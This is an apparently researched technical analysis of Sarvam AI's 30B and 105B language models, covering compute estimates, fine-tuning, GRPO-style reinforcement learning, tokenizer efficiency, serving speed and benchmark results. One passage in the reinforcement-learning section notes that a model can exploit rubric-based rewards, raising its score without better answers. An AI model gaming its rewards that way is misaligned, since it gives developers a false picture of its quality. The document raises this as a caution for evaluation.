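When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. With the active parameters that Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b-gguf* and Sarvam AI's page for the larger model list, the results are:

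- Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations
- Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

These estimates are probably low. The parameter counts exclude the output vocabulary table, and including it raises the estimates to about 3.3 × 10²³ and 8.2 × 10²³. The rule also omits the computation for comparing tokens with each other in attention, which grows with the length of the text. It covers only one successful pre-training run, not the ablations, the generation of synthetic text or the reinforcement learning.

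There seems to be no published estimate for either model to compare with these. Developers often don't clearly report how much computing their models used, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it for its database of AI models and explains its method in *Estimation*.

On a rough check, these estimates are well within what Sarvam's hardware could do. NVIDIA reports in a case study that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to more than 4,096 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual for training. If 4,096 of them ran at 40% of that speed, the 30B would take under two days to train and the 105B a little over five. NVIDIA also mentions "month-long pretraining runs" on Sarvam's early, unreliable clusters. Fewer chips, lower efficiency and repeated failures could easily explain why those runs took longer.

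Both Sarvam models used much less training compute than some rivals. Alibaba reports 36 trillion training tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-30B has about 3.3 billion active parameters. The same rule gives 7 × 10²³ operations, three times as many as for Sarvam 30B, which may partly explain why Qwen leads in most of Sarvam's general tests. DeepSeek-V3, whose design the 105B follows, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over four times as many as Sarvam 105B.

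### Supervised fine-tuning

A pre-trained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good responses, so it learns to respond in the same way.

Sarvam began with prompts from open datasets and used its own models to label each one by subject. Where a subject had too few prompts, or only easy ones, it generated more. It found most public datasets repetitive, low in quality and too easy, and easy questions limit learning because the model can already answer many of them. Sarvam then produced all the responses "internally" and filtered them for quality.

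"Internally" could mean that Sarvam's own models wrote the responses, or that Sarvam ran another developer's model on its own computers. In the second case, Sarvam 30B and 105B would have learned some of their reasoning by imitating that model, which is called distillation. Distillation is common and would not contradict the claim that pre-training started from scratch, but it would affect how much of the models' ability one can credit to Sarvam's methods.

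The fine-tuning data also includes many agent traces, which are step-by-step records of a model using tools. To fix a bug, for example, an agent might search the code, open a file, run a test, read the error, edit a line and run the test again. Training on the whole sequence teaches the model when to call a tool and how to use the result. Sarvam collected traces from simulated environments and real software repositories.

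Sarvam built a separate safety dataset covering standard risks and risks specific to India. It organised the data using a taxonomy of risks and an internal specification of how the model should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that some leading AI companies have published. It also used software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, a technique called automated red-teaming, and paired the prompts it found with safe responses.

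Sarvam gives no examples of the India-specific risks, though caste abuse and incitement between religious groups would be obvious candidates. It also doesn't say how much of the safety data is in Indian languages. The benchmark tables in its release post include no safety test, so they don't show how well the safety training worked.

### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate existing answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, and training makes the better ones more likely. Sarvam used prompts on mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use, some of them needing one reply and others many turns. Each prompt goes through these steps:

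1. The model writes several attempts.
2. A program or other grader gives each attempt a reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for that prompt.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Some rewards came from checks, such as whether an answer was correct or code ran properly. Others came from rubrics, or lists of criteria, for following instructions, formatting, structure and overall quality. Sarvam does not say what graded responses against the rubrics, but at this scale it was almost certainly another language model. Sarvam also adjusted the rewards to favour structured reasoning, concise responses and correct tool use.

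A rubric is easier to exploit than a test, because a model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Sarvam reports "no evidence of reward collapse", which presumably means that rewards never fell sharply. But exploiting a rubric raises rewards, so the lack of a collapse doesn't rule out exploitation.

The comparison in step 3 is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second model to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the average of the group instead and gives each attempt an advantage:

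A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 four times and gets 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly towards its one success than away from each failure. The table compares this with other outcomes.

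| Correct out of four | Pass rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

With pass-or-fail rewards, a pass rate of 0 or 1 means every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (The standard deviation is also zero, and the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) At a pass rate of 0.5, training can make the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. With a rubric, four correct answers might earn 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model could still learn something about style.

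Sarvam uses a custom version of the method and has not published its formula or the number of attempts per prompt. Gnani's *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 16 attempts per prompt and a variant that compares each attempt's score with the average of the others. Gnani discards any group of attempts whose scores are all the same.

### Choosing which prompts get more attempts

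Sarvam tried to avoid such wasted groups in advance. Before training, it tested prompts on open-source models and early versions of its own models, then removed prompts that were trivial or that the models consistently failed. During training, it used each prompt's current pass rate to estimate how much the model could learn from further attempts, and divided a fixed number of attempts among the prompts accordingly. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

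Sarvam has not published exactly how it measures "information gain", but a simple substitute is p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward when the model passes a fraction p of its attempts. This variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and is zero when p is 0 or 1.

The number of attempts also affects whether a prompt produces a useful mixture of successes and failures. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one of each is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the model solves a prompt half the time, four attempts produce a mixture 88% of the time. When it solves a prompt 5% of the time, four attempts produce one 19% of the time, and sixteen attempts 56%. Giving every prompt the same number of attempts would use too many on some and too few on others.

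### Updating the model

Attempts differ greatly in length, so many chips would sit idle if the system waited for the slowest one in each batch. Sarvam therefore runs generation, scoring and parameter updates separately. As a result, some attempts used for training come from a version of the model that is several updates old. Sarvam limits how old they can be but doesn't give the limit.

Old attempts also need a correction, because the current model might not have written them. For each token, the software computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Standard GRPO multiplies the advantage by ρ, but if a token in a good attempt has a ρ above a set limit, that token no longer affects the update. This prevents sudden changes in the model, but it also means the model learns nothing from those tokens.

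The Chinese company MiniMax argued in 2025 that those tokens are often important ones. A model may rarely write "wait" before checking its work, for example. If training raises the probability of "wait" from 1% to 3%, ρ is 3, and standard GRPO with a limit of 1.2 ignores the word. MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps the token but caps its weight:

contribution of a token = min(ρ, cap) × A × log(probability of the token)

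The software treats the first factor as a fixed number. With a cap of 1.2, "wait" still affects the update, but its weight is 1.2 instead of 3. Sarvam writes that its objective is "inspired by CISPO" and more stable than the standard methods, but it has not published a comparison.

The original GRPO also includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Sarvam left the penalty out because it can conflict with the goal of earning rewards. This also removes the need to run the reference model, but it leaves nothing in the objective that directly protects skills the rewards don't cover.

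Reinforcement learning improved Gnani's model at mathematics, science and following instructions, but made it worse at answering questions about passages in Indian languages, Raj and colleagues report. They attribute this to rewards that did not require an answer in the requested language. Sarvam's list of subjects for reinforcement learning doesn't mention Indian languages. Its rubric for following instructions may have covered the language of the reply, but without scores from before and after this stage, it's impossible to tell whether Sarvam avoided the problem.

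### What Sarvam has not disclosed

When Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in 2025, it promised regular model releases and "detailed technical findings". The February report *Sarvam new AI models launch* says the company did not specify whether it would publish the training data or full training code for the 30B and 105B models, and the March release included neither. In July, Sarvam announced a platform that gives customers access to datasets and training tools. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes the platform as featuring different models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

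Sarvam discloses much less about its training than some comparable projects, which limits what outsiders can check. NVIDIA has released datasets from each stage of training Nemotron 3 Nano, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have published their Indian-language corpus and the code that produced it.

| Not published | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| Sources of the pre-training data | Whether it contained benchmark questions, and how much of it other developers' models wrote |
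| Share of each language | Whether poor results in a language come from a lack of text |
| Results of the ablations | Whether the synthetic text and the chosen mixture helped |
| Models that wrote the fine-tuning responses | How much the Sarvam models learned by imitating others |
| Reward rubrics and the exact objective | Whether the custom method is more stable, and what behaviour it rewards |
| Training code and logs | The token counts, and with them the compute estimates |

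The missing data sources matter most for interpreting benchmark scores. Several tests in Sarvam's tables, including the mathematics contests AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, are older than the models' June 2025 knowledge cutoff, so Sarvam could have collected their questions and solutions online, even by accident. Developers can search their training data for test questions and remove them, but Sarvam doesn't mention doing this in its post. HMMT November 2025 took place after the cutoff, so it is a better test of whether the models can solve problems they haven't seen.

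## The tokenizer and the cost of serving Indian languages

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B share one tokenizer. Developers measure a tokenizer by its fertility, the average number of tokens it needs per word. Lower fertility makes a model cheaper and faster to use in a language, even if nothing else changes. Sarvam's largest speed claim, up to 10 times the throughput of a Qwen3 model on Indian-language text, depends heavily on lower fertility.

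### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with small units, often single bytes, and finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a collection of text. It adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" merge into "the".

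Indian scripts start at a disadvantage because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses three bytes for each of their letters and one for an English letter. If the text used to build a tokenizer contains little Odia, the tokenizer may never merge the bytes of Odia letters, and each letter then takes three tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports that Sarvam-M's tokenizer, which came from Mistral and has no tokens for the Odia script, turns a 37-character sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens. Sarvam 30B has a vocabulary twice as large, and about 20% of its tokens contain characters from the main Indian scripts, compared with 4% for Sarvam-M.

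The table shows how fertility affects the cost and generation time of a 20-word sentence, using a made-up price of Rs 100 per million tokens and a speed of 75 tokens per second.

| | 2 tokens per word | 6 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 40 | 120 |
| Time to write it | 0.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Price of a million such sentences | Rs 4,000 | Rs 12,000 |
| Words that fit in a 65,536-token window | 32,768 | 10,922 |

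These two rates are realistic. They are close to what Shravan measured for Odia with Sarvam 30B's tokenizer and with GPT-OSS's.

### What outside tests found

Sarvam AI published a chart comparing tokenizers on English and the 22 scheduled languages. It says its tokenizer beats other open-source ones on Indian text, by a wide margin for Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Several outside developers have since measured it. All were promoting their own tokenizers, so they had no reason to favor Sarvam's.

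Shravan used 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a set of professional translations of the same text into many languages. These are some of his results, in tokens per word:

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Average of 11 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
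| Sarvam-M | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 13.60 | 9.36 |

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can mislead when comparing languages because one Tamil word can express what takes several words in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) avoids this by dividing the number of tokens in a whole text by the number in its English translation. By that measure, Tamil needs 1.47 times as many tokens as English on Sarvam's tokenizer, compared with 1.9 times by the per-word figures. Hindi needs 1.31 times as many and Odia 1.43.

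The same test covers Santali and Manipuri, the two smaller languages that Sarvam singles out. Santali needs 1.81 times as many tokens as English with Sarvam's tokenizer and 13.72 times as many with GPT-4o's, which is essentially the one GPT-OSS uses. The gap is much narrower for Manipuri, which needs 2.50 times as many tokens as English with Sarvam's tokenizer and 3.07 times as many with GPT-4o's. But the test used Manipuri written in Bengali script, and Sarvam's advantage may be larger in the language's own Meitei script.

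In *indictok-256k*, a developer known as vivekvar tested tokenizers on all 22 scheduled languages. Sarvam's averaged 2.45 tokens per word, and 3.93 in its worst language. Gemma 3's averaged 3.38, with a worst case of 12.13, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.40, with a worst case of 16.55. These averages aren't comparable with Shravan's because the texts and languages differ. Results also depend on the counting rule. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that changing the rule altered the number of tokens per word about as much as changing the tokenizer did.

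Sarvam's claim was therefore right on average among tokenizers for models that write text, though not in every language. In Shravan's test, Sarvam's 2024 tokenizer, from Sarvam-1, needs fewer tokens for Tamil, Telugu and four other languages. Newer tokenizers have also overtaken the one in Sarvam 30B and 105B. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) describes one with the same vocabulary size that needs fewer tokens on 22 of 25 Indian languages, typically by 9%.

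An efficient tokenizer doesn't make a model's answers better. In the Nepali experiments, the model whose tokenizer split words into the fewest pieces produced the text that was furthest from the reference answers.

### The resemblance to Gemma 3

In Shravan's table, Sarvam 30B and Gemma 3 have the same fertility in English, Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Marathi and Assamese. Benki, Shankar, Dhankhar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for Gnani on different text in *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano*. Both tokenizers needed 1.4093 tokens per word in Hindi, 1.6942 in Bengali and 2.4189 in Tamil, but in Telugu Sarvam needed 2.5026 and Gemma 2.9304.

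Two tokenizers trained separately would rarely match this exactly. Sarvam most likely started from Gemma 3's vocabulary, kept its total size, and replaced tokens for some other languages with tokens for the Indian scripts that Gemma handles badly. The results for East Asian languages fit this explanation. Arimbur and colleagues' ratios imply that Sarvam's tokenizer needs about 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's for Japanese, but 13% fewer for Chinese, which would be surprising if the vocabulary had been designed from scratch for India.

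Sarvam also knew Gemma's tokenizer from building Sarvam-Translate. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* explains that the company chose Gemma because it tokenized Indian languages more efficiently than other open models. Sarvam planned to improve support for Manipuri, Santali and Kashmiri next. Its release post doesn't mention Gemma when describing the new tokenizer, but comparing the two vocabulary files would show whether one is based on the other.

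A developer can reuse a vocabulary and still train a model's weights from scratch, but the reuse does change what Sarvam can take credit for. Compared with Gemma 3's tokenizer, Sarvam's uses no fewer tokens in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Tamil, four of India's most spoken languages, but 59% fewer in Odia.

### What the tokenizer does less well

Sarvam's tokenizer is less efficient on romanized text than on native scripts. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same Wikipedia sentences in both forms and found that romanized Hindi needs 23% more tokens than Hindi in its native script, and romanized Tamil needs 36% more. With GPT-4's older tokenizer, romanized Hindi needs 60% fewer tokens than native-script Hindi. Sarvam's tokenizer still uses slightly fewer tokens per word than GPT-4o's on Hinglish social media posts (1.53 against 1.61).

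Code and arithmetic also cost more to serve. Shravan reports that Sarvam's tokenizer uses 13 to 21% more tokens than his own on two sets of Python problems and one set of school math problems. He attributes the difference to the share of the vocabulary that Sarvam gave to Indian scripts.

The effect on a business's costs depends mostly on the language. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-support chatbot. Switching the chatbot from English to Odia raises the bill by about 43% on Sarvam 105B and fivefold on GPT-4o.

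### How Sarvam measured speed

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, which mainly takes arithmetic. During decoding, it writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time reading weights and the KV cache from memory. A server can handle more users at once by replying to each more slowly, so a throughput figure means little without the speed each user gets.

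Sarvam published these results for Sarvam 30B:

| Hardware or text | Reported gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| H100, a high-end data-centre chip | 3 to 6 times the throughput per chip | Equal tokens per second for each user |
| L40S, a cheaper data-centre chip | 1.5 to 3 times | "Typical operating points", with larger gains at about 28,000 tokens in and 4,000 out |
| MacBook Pro M3 | 20 to 40% more tokens per second | Weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, at "common sequence lengths" |
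| Indian-language text | Up to 10 times | Same service targets, with the tokenizer counted |

Sarvam sensibly compared the models at equal speed per user on the H100, but the result is hard to assess because it calls the rival only "the Qwen3 baseline", without giving the model's size, the software that ran it or the precision of its weights. The rival is most likely Qwen3-30B. For the MacBook, Sarvam doesn't say what the 20 to 40% gain is relative to, so it could be Qwen3 or Sarvam 30B on ordinary software. The laptop version that Sarvam offers for download uses a different 4-bit format and the general-purpose program llama.cpp, so its users may not see the same gain.

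### What the software contributed

NVIDIA's engineering account is useful here because it starts from Sarvam 30B itself, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. *NVIDIA Blackwell Delivers 4x Inference Boost for India's Sarvam AI Models* (Ellis, 2026) dates the account to 18 February, the day of the launch. NVIDIA's profile of one of the account's writers, *Ashwin Srinivasan*, describes him as a founding engineer at Sarvam, so the account isn't an outside test of Sarvam's work.

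The engineers simulated voice agents, with an average of 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens. They required 95% of requests to produce the first token within a second and later tokens less than 15 milliseconds apart. The baseline ran on two H100 GPUs with SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

They first timed each step of a layer during prefill and rewrote the slow ones. NVIDIA reports that the time per layer fell from 3,432 to 2,575 microseconds. NVIDIA's post describes this in a heading as a 34% cut, but it is a 25% cut, or a 1.34-fold speed-up. Over nine-tenths of the saving came from two steps. The time to choose the experts fell from 560 to 134 microseconds, and the time to prepare queries and keys for attention fell from 414 to 54. The time to run the chosen experts, the slowest step at about 1,100 microseconds, barely changed.

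The engineers next changed the server's scheduling so that it mixed prefill and decoding in one batch instead of alternating between them, which raised total throughput by 15%. They then gave each stage its own H100, an arrangement called disaggregated serving, so the chips no longer had to exchange tokens within each layer. Each user's decoding speed rose to 1.5 times the baseline.

NVIDIA reports that software improvements roughly doubled throughput on H100s. A newer Blackwell chip, with weights compressed to 4 bits, doubled it again, giving the fourfold improvement in NVIDIA's headline. That comparison is at 75 tokens per second per user. The second doubling comes from new hardware and lower precision, so it doesn't explain Sarvam's H100 results.

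Sarvam's own figures exclude disaggregated serving. If the rest of the software was similar, it accounts for at most about a factor of two in the 3-to-6-fold lead over Qwen3. That leaves a factor of at least 1.5 to 3 for the model's design and any differences in how Sarvam ran the two models. The estimate is rough because software gains depend on the lengths of prompts and replies.

### Did Qwen3 get the same treatment?

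Sarvam writes that it rebuilt the serving system for Sarvam 30B "rather than relying on standard serving implementations", with code tailored to the model's architecture. It doesn't say that it optimised Qwen3, and its description suggests that it did not.

Much of that work could have helped Qwen3-30B too. Qwen's model also has 128 experts per layer and normalises its queries and keys before rotating them, so it has versions of the two steps where NVIDIA saved the most time. The sample command Sarvam AI published for its compressed 105B model turns on mixed batching and 8-bit weights through ordinary SGLang options, which are also available for other models. If the baseline ran on default settings, the lead of 3 to 6 times partly reflects engineering effort and overstates the advantage of Sarvam's model over a well-tuned Qwen3. The whole difference might still matter to a customer choosing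 between the two systems as delivered.

### What the design contributed

Sarvam 30B would probably keep some of its lead if both models were tuned equally. It has 19 layers to Qwen3-30B's 48, and Qwen's attention heads use keys and values twice as long, so Qwen's KV cache takes up about 98 KB per token at two bytes per number, five times as much as Sarvam's. A conversation with 28,000 tokens in and 4,000 out would take up 3.1 GB with Qwen and 0.6 GB with Sarvam, so a chip could hold about five times as many such conversations in the same amount of memory. This fits Sarvam's finding that the gains on the L40S grow with length.

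The difference in active parameters matters less, since it almost disappears once Sarvam's large output vocabulary is counted.

### What the tokenizer contributed

Throughput in tokens is the same measure for every language only if the tokenizers are equally efficient. To compare how many words two systems produce, one has to multiply:

gain in words = gain in tokens × (rival's fertility ÷ Sarvam's fertility)

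With Shravan's figures for Qwen3, the last factor is 3.4 for Hindi, 4.2 for Tamil and 6.9 for Odia. A threefold gain in tokens becomes a tenfold gain in Hindi words, which makes Sarvam's "up to 10 times" plausible. A sixfold gain would become twentyfold, so the claim is somewhat modest, perhaps because real systems don't get the full benefit of using fewer tokens. *MUTANT*, a 2026 paper on tokenizer design, reports that improving fertility by 39.5% over Llama 4's tokenizer raised throughput by 44%. In theory, 39.5% fewer tokens would allow a 65% increase.

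The tenfold figure depends on comparing Sarvam with Qwen3, which has one of the least efficient tokenizers for Indian languages. Compared with GPT-OSS, Sarvam's tokenizer contributes a factor of only 1.2 in Hindi and 1.3 in Tamil, and compared with Gemma 3 it gives no advantage in either language. All four tokenizers are about equally efficient in English.

Reasoning may reduce the benefit further. Sarvam 30B reasons by default in Sarvam's API, and Sarvam AI counts the reasoning tokens as output. If the model reasons in English, as Sarvam-M did, the tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the question and the final answer but not for the reasoning, which can be the longest part.

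## Sarvam's own benchmark results against models of similar size

Sarvam's benchmark tables only partly support its launch claims. Sarvam 30B clearly beats Gemma 27B, but it loses to Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B more often than it wins. On most tests, Sarvam 105B leads GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B but trails GPT-OSS-120B.

The scores come from Sarvam AI's release post and from the model cards on Hugging Face, which describe each model. They apply to the March versions, not to Sarvam-105B-1711, which the API now runs. Sarvam AI's API documentation still points to the company's model blog for benchmarks, so the difference is easy to miss.

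### The tests

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Math500 | Solve 500 problems from American school competitions |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write short Python functions that pass a set of checks |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve problems from programming contests |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects |
| MMLU Pro | Answer harder questions of the same kind, with up to ten options |
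| Arena Hard v2 | Write answers to difficult user requests that an LLM judge prefers to a fixed model's answers |
| IF Eval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Writing Bench | Write texts of many kinds, which another model grades |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics |
| AIME 2025, HMMT | Solve problems from contests for strong high-school students |
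| Beyond AIME | Solve harder problems in the style of AIME |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer expert-written questions meant to be very hard for AI |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts by searching the web |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in Python projects |
| Tau2 | Serve simulated customers, using tools and following company rules |

The score on most of these tests is the percentage of tasks the model completes correctly, but Arena Hard uses a win rate and Writing Bench uses a grade. The last three tests in the table are agentic, so their scores also depend on the tools and software around the model.

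### Sarvam 30B

The table shows Sarvam's results for the three rivals it mentioned most often. Sarvam left cells blank for Gemma because Gemma is not a reasoning model.

| Test | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 27B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 97.0 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 94.2 |
| HumanEval | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 92.7 | 81.8 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
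| MMLU | 85.1 | 81.2 | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 80.0 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Writing Bench | 78.7 | 71.4 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0 or 88.3 | | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 73.3 | | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 74.2 | | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Beyond AIME | 58.3 | | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | 35.5 | | 2.9 | 28.3 |
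| SWE-bench Verified | 34.0 | | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Tau2 | 45.7 | | 47.7 | 48.7 |

Sarvam 30B beats Gemma on seven of eight tests. Its largest lead by far is on LiveCodeBench, where models gain a lot from working through a problem before writing code. Gemma doesn't do this, and neither does Mistral's model, which scores only 26.0. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, Sarvam's lead is only 3.9 points. Gemma narrowly wins on Arena Hard, the test closest to ordinary chat.

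Sarvam 30B gets these results with 2.4 billion active parameters per token, while Gemma uses all of its roughly 27 billion. Sarvam 30B loses some of this compute advantage when it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer.

Sarvam 30B beats Qwen3-30B on five tests and loses on ten, and the AIME result depends on which of Sarvam's two scores is right. Many of the losses are small, including those on Math500, MMLU Pro and Tau2. The clear losses are on Arena Hard (23 points), GPQA Diamond (7 points) and Writing Bench (6 points). Sarvam 30B's best wins are on the agentic tests BrowseComp and SWE-bench.

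Sarvam beats GPT-OSS-20B on six benchmarks, loses on nine and ties on one. It does better on LiveCodeBench, MMLU Pro and Beyond AIME, and worse on Arena Hard and GPQA Diamond. Sarvam can fairly be called competitive in these two comparisons, but not ahead.

Sarvam also included four other models in its tables. Sarvam 30B beats two of them, Mistral's and OLMo 3.1, on most tests. It scores lower than Nemotron 3 Nano on eleven of sixteen tests and lower than GLM 4.7 Flash on twelve of sixteen. GLM 4.7 Flash scores 79.5 on Tau2 and 59.2 on SWE-bench. Sarvam 30B doesn't have the top score on any test in the tables, but it is second on LiveCodeBench, MMLU Pro and BrowseComp.

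Sarvam writes that Sarvam 30B's reasoning results significantly exceed "typical expectations for models with similar active compute". Four rivals, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Nano and GLM 4.7 Flash, use roughly 3 to 4 billion active parameters. All four beat Sarvam 30B on GPQA Diamond, and three beat it on AIME whichever score is right. Sarvam 30B uses somewhat fewer active parameters, so it may perform about as well as expected, but Sarvam's own scores do not show it significantly exceeding expectations.

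### Sarvam 105B

The larger model has a better record against the three rivals that Sarvam chose for it.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| MMLU | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 71.0 | 88.5 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
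| IF Eval | 84.8 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 83.5 |
| Writing Bench | 80.5 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Beyond AIME | 69.1 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 50.6 | 34.46 or 60.9 | 57.6 |
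| Tau2 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 53.2 |

Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on thirteen of fifteen tests. It beats Qwen3-Next on eleven and loses on three, and the SWE-bench result is disputed. It beats GPT-OSS-120B on five and loses on nine. It has the highest score of the four models on five tests: Math500, MMLU, Beyond AIME, BrowseComp and Tau2.

Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion active parameters and GPT-OSS-120B about 5 billion, so Sarvam 105B does two to three times as much arithmetic per token as either. This makes its wins over Qwen3-Next less surprising and its losses to GPT-OSS-120B more surprising. GLM-4.5-Air is the closest match in active parameters, with about 12 billion.

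Sarvam 105B is good at searching the web and handling customer service, but weaker at fixing software. It leads Qwen3-Next by 11.5 points on BrowseComp and by 13.3 on Tau2, but trails GLM-4.5-Air by 12.6 on SWE-bench. Sarvam says it trained the model on agent traces from real code repositories, so the company doesn't seem to have neglected this skill. The release post's discussion of the model's agentic abilities covers BrowseComp and Tau2 but leaves out SWE-bench.

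### Against older, larger models

Sarvam's second comparison for the 105B covers four models from the first half of 2025.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 64.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
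| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 55.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 81.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| HLE | 11.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

By these figures, Sarvam 105B beats Claude 4 Sonnet on seven of nine tests, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five each, and o4-mini on three. It scores highest of the five models on HMMT, BrowseComp and Tau2, and lowest on MMLU Pro and SWE-bench. The MMLU Pro result is to be expected from a smaller model, because models with more parameters can usually store more facts.

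R1's HLE score looks wrong. Sarvam reports 8.5, but DeepSeek's model card lists that score for the original January version and gives the May 2025 version 17.7. Sarvam's other scores for R1 on knowledge, mathematics and coding match DeepSeek's figures for the May version, so someone probably copied the HLE score from the wrong column. Using 17.7 changes Sarvam's record against R1 from five wins and four losses to four wins and five losses.

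The word Sarvam used in March, "competitive", still fits. But part of the result on BrowseComp comes from a year-old technique, training models to use search tools over many steps, which R1's developers had done much less of.

### Where Sarvam's figures disagree

The release post gives Sarvam 30B's score on AIME 2025 as 80.0 in its table and 88.3 in the text below it. Sarvam AI's model card and API documentation also give 88.3. All four places give 96.7 for the model with tools. Without tools, Sarvam 30B is 3.3 points ahead of Qwen3-30B if its score is 88.3 and 5 points behind if it is 80.0. With either score, it is behind GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Nano and GLM 4.7 Flash and ahead of OLMo 3.1.

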